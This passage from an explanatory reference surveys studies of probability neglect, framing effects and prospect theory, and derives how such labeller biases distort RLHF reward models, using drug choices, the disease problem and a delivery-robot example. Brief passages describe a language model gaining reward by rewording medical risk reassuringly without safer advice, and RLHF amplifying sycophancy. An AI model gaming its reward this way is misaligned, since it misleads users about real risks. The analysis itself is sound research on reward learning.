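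The evidence that any one person used minimax was also modest. Among people classed as minimax users, the median odds in favour of minimax were about 6 to 1 when they saw side effects alone and 10 to 1 when they also saw prices. Prospect theory had four adjustable parameters and minimax had one, so with 44 choices the BIC penalised prospect theory by about 11 points more. If both models had fitted a person equally well before the penalty, this would have given odds of about 290 to 1 for minimax. If prospect theory was the runner-up, it must therefore have fitted most of these people somewhat better than minimax before the penalty.

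In earlier simulations, Suter, Pachur and Hertwig found that prospect theory can closely fit choices made with simple rules that don't multiply values by weights. A good fit therefore doesn't prove that someone did this calculation.

People might also do some of both. Suter and colleagues tried a model in which an option's value depends partly on an emotional response that ignores probability and partly on a calculation that uses it. The estimated share of the emotional response was 0.20 for money and 0.44 for side effects. However, the model didn't fit better than the other two, and it didn't reduce the number of people whom no model described.

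### Evidence from brain imaging

Suter, Pachur and colleagues (2015), in *The Neural Basis of Risky Choice with Affective Outcomes*, repeated the procedure with 23 people in a brain scanner in Oslo. The side effects were fatigue, insomnia, depression and memory problems, with probabilities from 5 to 98 percent. Participants' choices differed between the drug and money versions 46 percent of the time.

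The average γ was 0.77 for money and 0.43 for side effects, and it was lower for side effects in 19 of the 23 people. The average curves give these weights:

| Probability | Weight for money | Weight for a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| 95% | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The weight of a side effect roughly doubles as its chance rises from 5 to 95 percent, while the weight of a loss of money increases almost tenfold. People therefore respond much less to the probability of a side effect than to the probability of losing money, but they do not ignore it completely. Six participants (26 percent) had a γ of 0.15 or less for side effects, which means they nearly ignored probability, and this is about the same as the share of minimax users in the experiment with 82 students. Taken at face value, the two experiments suggest that about a quarter of people nearly ignore the probability of a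 side effect and many others respond to it less than they would for money.

The scans showed more activity during drug choices in the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain that earlier studies often link to fear and other emotions. During money choices, the supramarginal gyrus, a region toward the back of the brain, was more active. Its activity also rose and fell with the decision weights the researchers estimated for each person. They compared the locations with a database of about 7,500 earlier imaging articles and concluded that people calculate more when choosing about money and draw more on emotion and personal memories when choosing about side effects.

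The brain scans are weaker evidence than the choices themselves. Activity in a region that earlier studies link to fear does not show that a person felt fear, because the same region can be active for other reasons. Suter and colleagues call this part of the work a first exploration. The money problems also contained two numbers per option and the drug problems only one, which could by itself produce more activity in regions associated with arithmetic during the money problems. A person with a very flat weighting curve and a person who used minimax might well produce similar scans.

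### Choosing quickly, and for other people

If emotion uses up mental capacity, people may turn to minimax because it takes less effort, and hurrying them should widen the gap. Philips, Pachur and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?*, tested this with 153 students in Belgium. They told about half to answer as fast as possible and the rest to take their time. The median answer took 3.0 seconds in the hurried group and 4.8 in the other.

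The gap appeared again, with participants choosing the higher expected value about 80 percent of the time with money and 65 percent with drugs. Hurrying did not widen it. The researchers compared expected value with a version of minimax that ranks outcomes by how upsetting people find them. For drugs, this version of minimax fitted 61.25 percent of the hurried group and 61.64 percent of the unhurried group. The time pressure was mild, since the hurried students set their own pace and reported no more stress than the others. Still, the result suggests that a few more seconds would not be enough to make people use the probabilities. Philips and colleagues speculate that people may instead be trying to avoid regret, or that a vivid outcome may draw attention away from its probability.

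A labeller usually judges advice meant for someone else, and might weigh the risks less emotionally than a patient would. Popovic, Pachur and Gaissmaier tested this in two experiments in *The gap between medical and monetary choices under risk persists in decisions for others* (2019), and found that the gap remained when people chose for someone else. Of the studies that use this procedure, theirs comes closest to a labeller's position. Philips and colleagues also cite work by Frank and Pachur, who found a similar gap in younger and older adults, so it is not limited to students.

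Pachur is a co-author of all these drug studies, and they share one basic procedure. Any flaw in it would therefore affect them all.

### Whether the prices could produce the result

The procedure's main weakness is that it treats stated prices as an accurate measure of how bad people find each side effect. Suppose the student in the example offers 25 francs to avoid insomnia but really finds it as bad as losing 35. The expected losses are then 3.0 francs for drug A and 3.5 for drug B, so a student who minimizes expected loss picks drug A. In the money version, the loss is still 25 francs, so the same student picks the other option. The analysis would count this as a reversal and as evidence for minimax, even though the student used the probabilities correctly both times.

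Random errors in the prices probably don't explain the whole gap. In a separate study, Pachur and Galesic asked people for their prices twice and found no link between inconsistent prices and the size of the gap. But asking twice cannot reveal an error that people make both times. For example, students with little money might offer only five times as much to avoid memory loss as to avoid fever, even if they dread memory loss far more than five times as much.

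The ratings in Study 1 of the 2014 paper give some reason to suspect that people underpriced the most serious side effects more than the others. People rated the six side effects with the highest median prices as 1.9 to 2.7 points more upsetting than losing the money, compared with 1.1 to 1.6 points for the six with the lowest. These ratings show that the side effects are affect-rich, but they may also reflect this underpricing. Someone who underpriced serious side effects would avoid them more than the prices predict, and so would appear to neglect probability.

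The fitted models are poorly suited to detecting this error. They assume that the value of an outcome is its price raised to a power α, which the researchers capped at 1, so the value could never grow faster than the price. The estimate for drug choices reached the cap in Study 1, though not in Study 3. There is a further difficulty when the probabilities are small. Each option has only one bad outcome, so its value is roughly proportional to:

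price^α × p^γ

Doubling α then ranks the options in the same order as halving γ. It is therefore hard to tell whether a person cares more about severity than the prices suggest or less about probability.

Pachur and colleagues repeated their classification with the upset ratings instead of prices and got very similar results. This makes underpricing a less likely explanation, but a ten-point scale can also understate the difference between a mild side effect and a terrible one. The extreme probabilities in the experiment with 82 students also make underpricing less likely, because the approximation above fails near certainty. A direct test would vary only the probability of a given side effect.

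### Feeling, numbers and size

McGraw and colleagues' objection to the shock study applies here too, because the money problems state outcomes as numbers and the drug problems state them as words. If the lack of numbers caused the gap, the gap should have been narrower for students who saw their own prices beside the side effects. The prices made almost no difference, as the average γ for side effects was 0.34 without them and 0.35 with them.

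This is the best evidence in these studies against the objection, but it has limits. Prices could have multiplied the odds of choosing the option with the higher expected value by anywhere from 0.69 to 1.26 (95 percent confidence interval). Students could also have ignored the prices, just as they could have ignored the probabilities.

Suter and colleagues also compared outcomes that people rated more upsetting with those they rated less upsetting, within the money problems and within the drug problems. For money, γ was 0.23 for the more upsetting losses and 0.42 for the less upsetting ones. For side effects, it was 0.22 and 0.29. The contrast between words and numbers cannot explain these differences, but the size of the outcome might. The median loss was 200 francs in the more upsetting group and 15 francs in the less upsetting group, so people may pay less attention to probability when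 more is at stake.

A cleaner comparison would use outcomes of the same kind and stated value that differ only in the feelings they evoke, as with the $500 coupons in the 2001 paper. Petrova, van der Pligt and Garcia-Retamero (2014), in *Feeling the numbers*, similarly describe people as less sensitive to the chance of winning a $100 voucher when it is for a romantic dinner than when it is for an electricity bill. Both vouchers are prizes, though, so the comparison provides little evidence about frightening outcomes.

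### How often the rules would disagree

Pachur and colleagues designed their problems so that expected value and minimax would often conflict. They used prices from a pilot study to give the drug with the worse side effect the smaller expected loss. In 40 of the 44 problems that the 82 students answered, one drug had a milder but more likely side effect than the other. Such problems are good for telling the two rules apart, but the reversal rates of around 40 percent can't be used to estimate how many preference labels would be wrong.

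If one answer's harm is both worse and more likely, expected value, minimax and any weighting curve that rises with probability all favour the other answer. The labels at risk of distortion are those for choices between a rare, serious harm and a common, mild one. For example, one answer might recommend a drug that causes a stroke in one patient in 10,000, and the other a drug that makes one patient in five feel sick. A labeller who ignored the probabilities would prefer the second drug even if the chance of a stroke were one in a million.

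## The disease problem and other ways of wording the same risk

The drug experiments changed the outcome and kept its stated value the same. Experiments on framing effects change only the wording.

### One disease, two descriptions

The best-known example comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students in the United States and Canada to imagine an unusual disease that would kill an expected 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read about lives saved and another about deaths:

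| | Lives saved (152 people) | Deaths (155 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Certain programme | "200 people will be saved": chosen by 72% | "400 people will die": chosen by 22% |
| Risky programme | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody: chosen by 28% | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die: chosen by 78% |

Saving 200 of 600 people means 400 die, so both groups faced the same choice, but the share choosing the certain programme differed between them by 50 percentage points.

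Prospect theory explains this by a change of reference point. Someone who reads that 200 people will be saved tends to start from 600 deaths and count each survivor as a gain. Someone who reads that 400 will die tends to start from no deaths and count each one as a loss. The value function given earlier, with probabilities left unweighted for now, then produces opposite choices:

Lives saved: v(200) ≈ 106, against 1/3 × v(600) ≈ 93

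Deaths: v(−400) ≈ −439, against 2/3 × v(−600) ≈ −418

The certain programme has the higher value in the first line and the risky one in the second, because the value function flattens as the numbers grow. Saving 600 people feels less than three times as good as saving 200, and 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400. Loss aversion makes no difference, since it multiplies both losses by 2.25. Probability weighting strengthens the preference for the gamble when the outcomes are described as deaths. Prelec's formula with γ at 0.61 gives a two-thirds chance a weight of 0.56, which raises the gamble's value from −418 to about −352.

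### How well the effect has held up

The disease problem has replicated far better than the kiss experiment. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) gave it to 6,271 people in 36 samples, changing the wording to name the participants' own country and omit the word "Asian". The effect size was 0.60 (99 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.67), about half the original 1.13. The effect was statistically significant in 31 of the 36 samples and did not differ detectably by country or between laboratory and online samples. The participants included 1,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, whose situation resembles a labeller's more than a student's does.

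*A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) cites a survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries that found an effect of nearly the same size. It also cites a pooled analysis of more than 40 studies modelled on the disease problem, in which, on average, 63 percent of participants chose the certain option when the wording described gains and 41 percent chose it when the wording described losses.

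If those choices were preference labels, a Bradley-Terry fit would score the certain option at +0.53 relative to the gamble in the first wording and −0.36 in the second. As in the kiss replication, the ranking reverses because the options were closely matched. If 88 percent of labellers had preferred one answer, the same shift would only have lowered that share to about 75 percent.

The effect does not depend on the number 600 or on human lives. Kühberger reports that DeKay and colleagues varied the subject (people, money, animals or crops), the amounts, the probabilities and the layout in *Accelerating Psychological Science With Metastudies*, and found an average difference of about 26 percentage points. Most serious side effects are rare, so we also need to know whether wording still matters at small probabilities. *Probabilities and the Risky-Choice Framing Effect*, a preregistered experiment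 with 807 people, found that the framing effect was smaller at extremes such as 1 percent but still sizeable.

At least one attempt to replicate the effect has clearly failed. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, rewrote the problem as a choice about loosening COVID-19 restrictions and put it to 1,000 Americans in 2020. Responses to the two wordings differed by about 5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This result looks like an exception, because most of the 11 other estimates from that year that Gaines collected showed an effect at least as large as the 2014 replication did. His gain wording mentioned saving 200 "of those 600 people", which makes it easier to work out what happens to the rest. That change is unlikely to be the main reason for the small difference, though, because responses to the loss wording departed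 further from the original results.

### What a description leaves out

The phrase "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400. The psychologist David Mandel argued that this ambiguity produces the framing effect, since a reader may take the phrase to mean at least 200. *Exactly* (2013), a post on the research blog Data Colada, reports a replication in which the effect persisted with more precise wording.

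The framing effect does depend, though, on how completely the options are described. Kühberger describes an experiment in which the effect disappeared when the certain option mentioned both the 200 survivors and the 400 deaths. DeKay and Dou (2024) found in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* that the effect can grow, vanish or reverse depending on whether each description gives the good news, the bad news or both. DeKay then repeated the experiment with 1,697 people, and *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete* (2026) reports that an effect remained among the 477 who chose between fully described options. A full description therefore probably weakens the effect without removing it.

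Wording can also make a gamble sound like a certainty. Tversky and Kahneman offered 81 people a choice between a 25 percent chance of $30 and a 20 percent chance of $45, and 42 percent chose the $30 option. They told another 85 people that they had a 25 percent chance of reaching a second stage, where they could have either $30 for sure or an 80 percent chance of $45. This group had to choose before the game began, so their overall odds were the same as the first group's, yet 74 percent chose the $30 option. One participant in ten played for real money.

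Medical advice can also describe the same risk in different ways. A vaccine that always works against one of two equally common strains halves the risk of disease, and so does a vaccine that works half the time. Tversky and Kahneman cite an unpublished study in which people found the first description more attractive.

### A small loss that improves a bet

*The Affect Heuristic and the Attractiveness of Simple Gambles* (Bateman, Dent and colleagues, 2007) reports experiments that slightly changed a bet's outcomes as well as its wording. Participants rated the bet as more attractive when its outcomes were made worse. The basic bet offered 7 chances in 36 of winning $9 and otherwise nothing. Each participant rated one version from 0 (not at all attractive) to 20 (extremely attractive). The British version, with 105 students in three groups, used the same numbers in pounds and pence.

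| If the bet doesn't win | Expected value | Mean rating, Oregon | Mean rating, East Anglia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win nothing | 1.75 | 9.4 | 9.3 |
| Lose 0.05 | 1.71 | 14.9 | 13.2 |
| Lose 0.25 | 1.55 | 11.7 | 12.6 |

Bateman and colleagues attribute this to how easily people can attach a feeling to a number. Seven chances in 36 is plainly poor. People need something to compare $9 with before they can judge it, and it looks very good beside a loss of five cents. In one test, only 9 percent of people who saw the basic bet gave the $9 one of the two most favourable ratings, compared with 44 percent of those who saw it with the small loss. Increasing the prize tenfold had much less influence than adding the loss. In separate groups of 50, the basic bet averaged 8.7 and a version with a $90 prize averaged 10.5, a difference that was not statistically significant.

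Another comparison changed only the wording. Fifty people rated the bet with the phrase "you win nothing" for the losing numbers, and their average rating was 9.0. Another 50 rated it with "you lose nothing", and their average was 13.2. The wording shifts the reference point again, since getting nothing is disappointing compared with a possible win and a relief compared with a possible loss.

The result reversed when people could compare the bets. Forty-four students who rated both gave the basic bet 13.1 and the version with a 5p loss 9.8. This matters for preference labels because labellers normally see two answers together. If both answers describe the same bet, the labeller can notice that one contains an extra loss.

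But two answers usually recommend different things, so the labeller can't compare two versions of the same bet. Bateman and colleagues also tested this situation, by asking people to choose between one of the bets and a sure gain. Among 96 Oregon students, 33 percent chose the basic bet over a sure $2, compared with 61 percent for the bet with the small loss. The gap was similar among 120 adults in Aberdeen, at 42 and 63 percent. When the sure gain was $4 or £4, the difference was small and not statistically significant. Mentioning a trivial drawback might therefore make labellers more likely to prefer a risky recommendation to a cautious one.

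Choosing labellers who are good with numbers may not help. The same paper cites a finding that these are the people who respond to the small loss, presumably because they are quicker to compare it with the $9.

### Percentages and "1 in 100"

The format of a probability in an answer also affects how large the risk seems. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (2021) reports that people judged a risk 11 percentage points higher when they read it as "x in 100" than when they read it as a percentage. The difference was 13 points for "x in 1,000" and 30 for "1 in x".

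A common explanation is denominator neglect, which means focusing on the top number of a fraction and giving too little weight to the bottom one. For example, some people would rather draw from a bowl with 9 winning beans in 100 than from one with 1 in 10, although the second gives a better chance. But denominator neglect cannot fully explain why "1 in x" seems worst, because someone who looked only at the top number would find "10 in 100" more alarming than "1 in 10".

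Emotion is another possible explanation. *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates* (2024) suggests that the "1" makes readers imagine a single person being harmed. It also describes an earlier study in which people saw more danger in a statement that ten of every 100 patients would commit violence than in a "10% chance" of violence. Both explanations could be true, and neither study shows how much each contributes.

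Kube, Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, varied the number format and the positive or negative wording in one experiment. They recruited 244 people online and described four fictional medicines. For an antidepressant that could cause palpitations, each person read one of four statements:

- a 1% chance of the side effect occurring
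- a 1 in 100 chance of it occurring
- a 99% chance of it not occurring
- a 99 in 100 chance of it not occurring

Participants then estimated their own risk from 0 to 100 percent. They gave higher estimates when the statement described the side effect occurring rather than not occurring (partial η² = .074) and when it used a frequency rather than a percentage (partial η² = .072). Partial η² is the share of variation that a factor explains after setting aside the other factors. Each figure corresponds to a difference of a little over half a standard deviation. The two effects had no measurable interaction, so "1 in 100" should produce estimates about one standard deviation higher than "99% not".

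The effects were slightly larger for a 10 percent risk and about half as large, by the same measure, for a 0.1 percent risk. At 0.01 percent, neither effect was statistically significant, but the response scale allowed only whole percentages, so it could hardly have detected a difference between such small risks.

These answers are less clearly irrational than they look, because the researchers told participants that the stated figures were averages and that their own risk might differ. A person could reasonably treat the wording as a hint about how worried to be. Changing what people expect also does not necessarily change what they experience. In two later experiments, Kube and colleagues applied a placebo cream and described its supposed risk of itching using the different wordings, which did not affect how many people reported an itch.

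Wording can also change stated decisions, even among experts. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better than talking about change in risk* describes a survey of general practitioners about a drug to prevent death from heart disease. Of those asked whether they would take it to halve their risk over ten years, 68 percent (90 of 132) said yes, compared with 18 percent (25 of 136) of those asked whether they would take it to raise their chance of avoiding such a death from 98 to 99 percent. Both questions can describe the same drug, but only the second gives the starting risk of 2 percent, so part of the difference may come from the missing information rather than the wording.

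### Two wordings of one medical answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to treat severe joint pain. One answer recommends a strong medicine that causes serious stomach bleeding in 1 percent of patients. It could describe the risk in either of these ways:

- "This medicine should relieve most of the pain. 1 in 100 people who take it develop serious stomach bleeding."
- "This medicine should relieve most of the pain. 99% of people who take it do not develop serious stomach bleeding."

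The competing answer recommends a milder medicine that relieves half the pain and does not cause bleeding. The following prediction is based on experiments on other tasks rather than studies of labellers.

| What changes | Most relevant result | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|
| Only the strong medicine's risk, with separate groups of labellers seeing each wording | Kube and colleagues: "1 in 100" makes people expect more side effects than "99% not" | The strong medicine wins more often with "99%" |
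| Both answers, which speak either of harm suffered or of harm avoided | Tversky and Kahneman: loss wording makes people readier to gamble | The strong medicine wins more often when both answers speak of harm suffered |
| The strong medicine's answer also mentions a trivial drawback, such as a bitter taste | Bateman and colleagues: a tiny loss makes a bet more attractive against a sure gain | The strong medicine wins slightly more often with the drawback |

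Under the first two predictions, labellers should choose the strong medicine less often if only its description is worded in terms of harm, but more often if both descriptions are. In the second case, the milder medicine would also sound like a loss, because it leaves every patient with half the pain. The first case is probably more common in labelling, since a model writes each answer separately and may not use the same terms in both.

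The first prediction is also the better supported for this example, because it comes from statements about a 1 percent side effect. The prediction from the disease problem relies on an effect that is weaker at extreme probabilities, and it concerns only the difference between the wordings. With the weights given earlier, cumulative prospect theory predicts that most people would be cautious about a 1 percent chance of serious bleeding under both wordings. The third prediction is the most speculative, since a bitter taste may not make pain relief feel better the way a five-cent loss makes $9 feel better.

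If the first prediction is right, the reward model's score would depend on the wording of a recommendation as well as its content. Suppose the strong medicine wins 39 percent of comparisons with the "1 in 100" wording and 61 percent with the "99%" wording, the same gap as in the pooled disease results. Its fitted score relative to the milder medicine would rise from −0.45 to +0.45, although the advice and the risk are the same. A language model trained on that score could get more reward by switching to the reassuring wording, without recommending anything safer.

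## A robot that rarely collides: how distorted choices change the learned reward

The two wordings of the medical answer changed the score of only one recommendation. A distortion in how labellers weigh probability can do wider damage, because a system may apply what it learned from one risk to others with very different odds.

### From 10 seconds to 79

Suppose a delivery robot can cross a crowded hall or take a longer way round. Crossing the hall saves b seconds but has a probability p of bumping into somebody. The labeller considers a bump as bad as a delay of h = 1,000 seconds. If the labeller weighs probabilities by Prelec's curve, crossing the hall is worth:

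b − w(p) × h

The developer assumes expected utility instead, and looks for the harm H that makes the following formula fit the labels:

b − p × H

Under the Bradley-Terry model, labellers split evenly when two routes are equally good, so the labels show how much time the short route must save before most people choose it. With a 1 percent chance of a bump and γ at 0.61, w(p) is 0.079 and the switch comes at 79 seconds, although the expected harm is only 10. The developer's formula has the same switching point only if 0.01 × H is 79, which makes H 7,900. In general:

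H = h × w(p)/p

This leaves out the curvature of the value function and loss aversion. If labellers counted the time saved as a gain and the bump as a loss, loss aversion would multiply H by roughly another factor of 2.25.

When the chance of a bump is 1 percent, the inflated harm makes no difference, because the robot crosses the hall exactly when the labellers would. At a narrow doorway where the chance is 50 percent, a labeller would go through to save 450 seconds, or seven and a half minutes. The robot multiplies the inflated harm of 7,900 seconds by 0.5, so it goes through only if that saves at least 3,950 seconds. That is more than an hour, and almost nine times the saving the labeller would require.

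If the labels had covered only the doorway, the estimate of H would have been about 900, and the robot would have treated the 1 percent risk in the hall as equivalent to losing 9 seconds. The labeller would find that reckless, but it is close to the expected harm of 10 seconds. Labels about moderate risks therefore give a better estimate of the true harm than labels about rare ones. At a risk of 37 percent the estimate is exact, because Prelec's curve crosses the line w(p) = p there.

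The next table gives H as a multiple of the true harm. The last column describes a labeller who neglects probability and wants 79 seconds whatever the value of p. For this labeller, H is proportional to 1/p, so the harm looks ten times as bad each time p falls tenfold.

| Chance of harm in the labels | γ = 0.61 | γ = 0.5 | Probability neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 39 | 72 | 79 |
| 1% | 7.9 | 11.7 | 7.9 |
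| 10% | 1.9 | 2.2 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.16 |

The column for γ = 0.5 can represent a more dreaded harm. Suppose the labeller considers frightening a toddler exactly as bad as bumping into an adult, but has the flatter curve for frightening the toddler. From labels given at a 1 percent probability, the developer would conclude that frightening the toddler is about 48 percent worse. The robot would then accept up to 1.48 bumps to avoid frightening one toddler, a trade the labeller would reject if asked about harms that were sure to happen.

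The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, and the average curves from the brain-imaging study of drug choices would produce a bigger gap. With those curves, a 5 percent chance of a side effect would look more than four times as bad as a 5 percent chance of losing an amount of money that the person considered equally bad.

### How far to trust the multiplier

The figure of 7.9 comes from putting Tversky and Kahneman's 0.61, an estimate for gains, into Prelec's formula instead of theirs. A bump is a loss, so their own curve for losses is the more natural one to use:

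w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.69

This curve gives a 1 percent chance a weight of about 0.040, which makes H four times the true harm. That is below the earlier range, which started at five to six times. The formulas differ more as the harm gets rarer. At 1 in 1,000, this curve makes the harm look 8.4 times as bad, while Prelec's curve with a parameter of 0.61 makes it look 39 times as bad. The harms that developers worry about most are often rarer still, and for those the choice of formula can matter more than anything in the labels.

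Researchers disagree on whether people overweight small chances of loss more than small chances of gain. Tversky and Kahneman's curves give a 1 percent chance a weight of 0.040 for losses and 0.055 for gains. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) cites other estimates in which the height of the curve is 0.84 for losses and 0.65 for gains. If the two curves were otherwise alike, unlikely losses would get about 29 percent more weight than equally unlikely gains.

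*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) models people as having no fixed weighting curve. They find it hard to compare a lottery with a list of sure payments, so their answers drift toward the middle of the list and small chances look overvalued. If an experimenter instead asks what chance of a prize is as good as a given payment, the model predicts that answers will again drift toward the middle, but now people will appear to give small chances too little weight. Labellers do neither task, but if they gave small chances too little weight, H would be too low and the robot would be too bold. The drug studies make this less likely for dreaded outcomes, since their participants chose between two options and still responded weakly to probability.

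### Separating the harm from the weight

As with the $79 side effect earlier, labels at a single probability cannot show whether the labeller finds a bump very bad or overweights its chance. w(p) and h affect the choice only through their product, so more labels at that probability would not help.

Asking about a second probability shows that the labeller distorts probabilities, but it does not determine the size of the harm. Suppose the labeller wants 79 seconds for a 1 percent risk and 39 for a 0.1 percent risk. Prelec's formula fits both answers with γ = 0.61 and a harm of 1,000 seconds. But Tversky and Kahneman's formula fits them almost as well with γ = 0.40 and a harm of about 710 seconds.

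Asking the labeller about a bump that is sure to happen would distinguish between them, because both curves give certainty a weight of 1. The labeller would accept that bump only to save 1,000 seconds or more. Such questions are awkward for serious harms, since few people can say what they would accept in exchange for a stroke that was sure to happen. If the curve depends on how much a harm frightens people, the developer would also need separate questions for each kind of harm.

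Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, represent a person's attitude to risk by a utility function over total reward, with no probability weighting. They show that even when the reward is known, watching someone act in one environment leaves many utility functions possible, and some of these predict the wrong behaviour once the probabilities change. Observations from several environments narrow the range. They describe learning the reward and the attitude to risk together as the most interesting and challenging version of the problem, and leave it for later work. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) lists prospect theory as something still to be added to its analysis.

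All of these remedies assume a particular kind of decision-maker. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. They showed that without assumptions about the planner, any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because some planner will always connect the two. A labeller who avoids the hall may dislike bumps and choose well, but the same choices fit a labeller who loves bumps and always picks the option they like least, or one who wants nothing and acts from habit.

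To infer a person's reward from their behavior, a developer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which no observation can supply. They argue that choosing the simplest explanation isn't enough, because absurd explanations are often simpler than the reasonable one, and reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost no complexity. More observations don't help either, since their argument already assumes perfect knowledge of how the person behaves.

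For the robot, asking about several probabilities works only because the developer has already assumed that labellers multiply a harm by a weight, and that any weight other than p is a mistake. But a labeller who wants 79 seconds for a 1 percent risk may simply dislike exposing strangers to risk. The choices can't rule this out, so the developer has to argue the point on other grounds or ask the labellers.

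### Drivers, cups and a simulated robot

In *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020), thirty people recruited online made risky choices of this kind. They imagined returning a rental car as a traffic light turned yellow. They could accelerate and risk a $500 ticket, or stop and pay a fine for returning the car late. When the light had a 5 percent chance of turning red, accelerating had the better expected result, but most people chose to stop. They did so whether the researchers stated the 5 percent, gave no figure, or said that the light had turned red for 19 of the last 380 cars that accelerated. When one option was far better than the other, people chose it 93 percent of the time.

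Kwon and colleagues then compared two models of the drivers' choices. One combined expected reward with a rationality parameter, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and the other used cumulative prospect theory. The models did equally well when the light had a 95 percent chance of turning red, but prospect theory did much better at 5 percent. The rationality parameter cannot explain why a majority chose the worse option, because lowering it only moves the predicted choices toward an even split. A developer who kept the assumption of expected utility would therefore have to conclude that the drivers counted a $500 ticket as a loss of more than $500.

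The comparison somewhat favours the prospect-theory model because it has more adjustable parameters. In a second task, people could build a stable tower of cups for 20 points or an unstable one that was worth 105 points but fell 80 percent of the time. Most chose the stable tower, and the prospect-theory model fitted this well. But with Tversky and Kahneman's standard parameter values, the theory predicts the opposite choice, since the unstable tower has a value of about 15.7 and the stable one 14.0. The good fit therefore came from adjusting the parameters to the choices. The unstable tower also averaged only one point more than the stable one, so calling people's choice a mistake is a little harsh.

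Kwon and colleagues wanted to predict what people would do, while Tung and colleagues studied what happens to a learned reward. They used the simulated robot among pedestrians from the beginning of this reference. No humans took part, and formulas generated the labels, so the experiment cannot show that people weigh a robot's collisions the way the formulas do.

The robot could take seven actions. Its true reward was a weighted sum of five features: distance from pedestrians, how far they had to swerve, progress, smoothness of the path and number of collisions. Some simulated labellers compared actions by expected utility. Others used cumulative prospect theory, with either Tversky and Kahneman's parameter values or a more distorting set in which γ was 0.5 and losses counted three times as much as gains. Tung and colleagues trained two learners on each set of labels. One assumed that labellers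 used expected utility, and the other estimated the reward weights and the prospect-theory parameters together.

They measured regret, which is how much worse the learned model's chosen action is than the one the simulated labeller would choose, in scenes left out of training. Each learner did best on labels from its own kind of labeller. With prospect-theory labels, the prospect-theory learner's regret fell steadily as the number of comparisons grew, while the expected-utility learner's stayed higher. With expected-utility labels, the prospect-theory learner's extra parameters made it perform worse, so a developer who assumes distortion where there is none also gets a worse model, at least when data are limited.

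The result supports the derivation, because a learner with the wrong model did not recover just by getting more labels. It is also largely expected, since the successful learner already had the right type of formula. Real labellers may follow neither model, but *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) offers some reassurance. It proves that a tiny error in the assumed model of a person can cause a large error in the reward, but only in a contrived case. In its experiments, the error in the reward shrank consistently as the model of the person improved.

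Two details limit what the robot experiment can show about rare harms. First, the experiment simulated each action only 50 times, so no outcome could have a probability between zero and 2 percent. With the values that Tung and colleagues used, Prelec's curve makes a 2 percent chance look about four to seven times as large, but it inflates much rarer events far more. Second, regret compares the robot's choice with the labeller's, so a robot that perfectly copied an overcautious labeller would have no regret. To get a robot that weighs the odds correctly, a developer would have to keep the learned reward weights and discard the learned probability curve. That works only if the learner separated the two correctly, and low regret is encouraging but does not prove that it did.

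### Why more labellers do not help

Suppose crossing the hall saves 30 seconds at a 1 percent risk of a bump. Its true advantage is 30 − 10 = 20 seconds, but labellers who follow the curve see a disadvantage of 49 seconds. With β at 0.05 per second, only 8 percent of these labellers would choose the hall, compared with 73 percent if they weighed the risk correctly. Increasing the sample from 100 to 10,000 people would reduce the standard error from about 2.7 percentage points to 0.27, but the estimate would still centre on 8 percent.

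Averaging would help if some labellers gave the risk too much weight and others too little. Even then, the errors would not cancel exactly, because the logistic curve is not a straight line.

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make a similar argument about a different bias. They hypothesize that stressful working conditions could change what labellers prefer, and their numbers are illustrative, not measured. If stress affects a fraction f of the labels and changes the chance of preferring one answer by δ in those labels, the overall share preferring that answer changes by f × δ. For example, a 15-point change in a fifth of the labels turns an even split into 53 to 47, and the fitted difference in score rises from 0 to 0.12.

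Their calculation also separates bias from correlation. Labellers from the same vendor may give similar answers. In a workforce of 1,000, divided into groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the labels carry as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation makes every estimate less certain but leaves the average shift at 3 points. Hiring from unrelated vendors would reduce the correlation, but it would not remove a bias that people everywhere share, as may be the case with overweighting small chances.

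Training can then enlarge the difference. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, a change of Δr in the score difference between two answers multiplies their relative odds in the ideal trained model by exp(Δr/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.1, the small change of 0.12 multiplies the odds by 3.3. In the robot example, the change from 73 to 8 percent is a Δr of −3.45, which would divide the odds of crossing the hall by about 31 even with λ at 1.

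The preference for long answers shows that this can happen with real labels. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that a model told to prefer longer answers matched about 57 percent of the human labels in two public datasets, and cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies this slight skew. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a similar result for answers that agree with the user. With enough data and a flexible enough reward model, the sign of the labellers' average bias determines which way the trained model moves. Nobody has shown the same for overweighted risks, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistency in two real datasets leaned systematically in one direction, so it would not average out.

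### Hidden context

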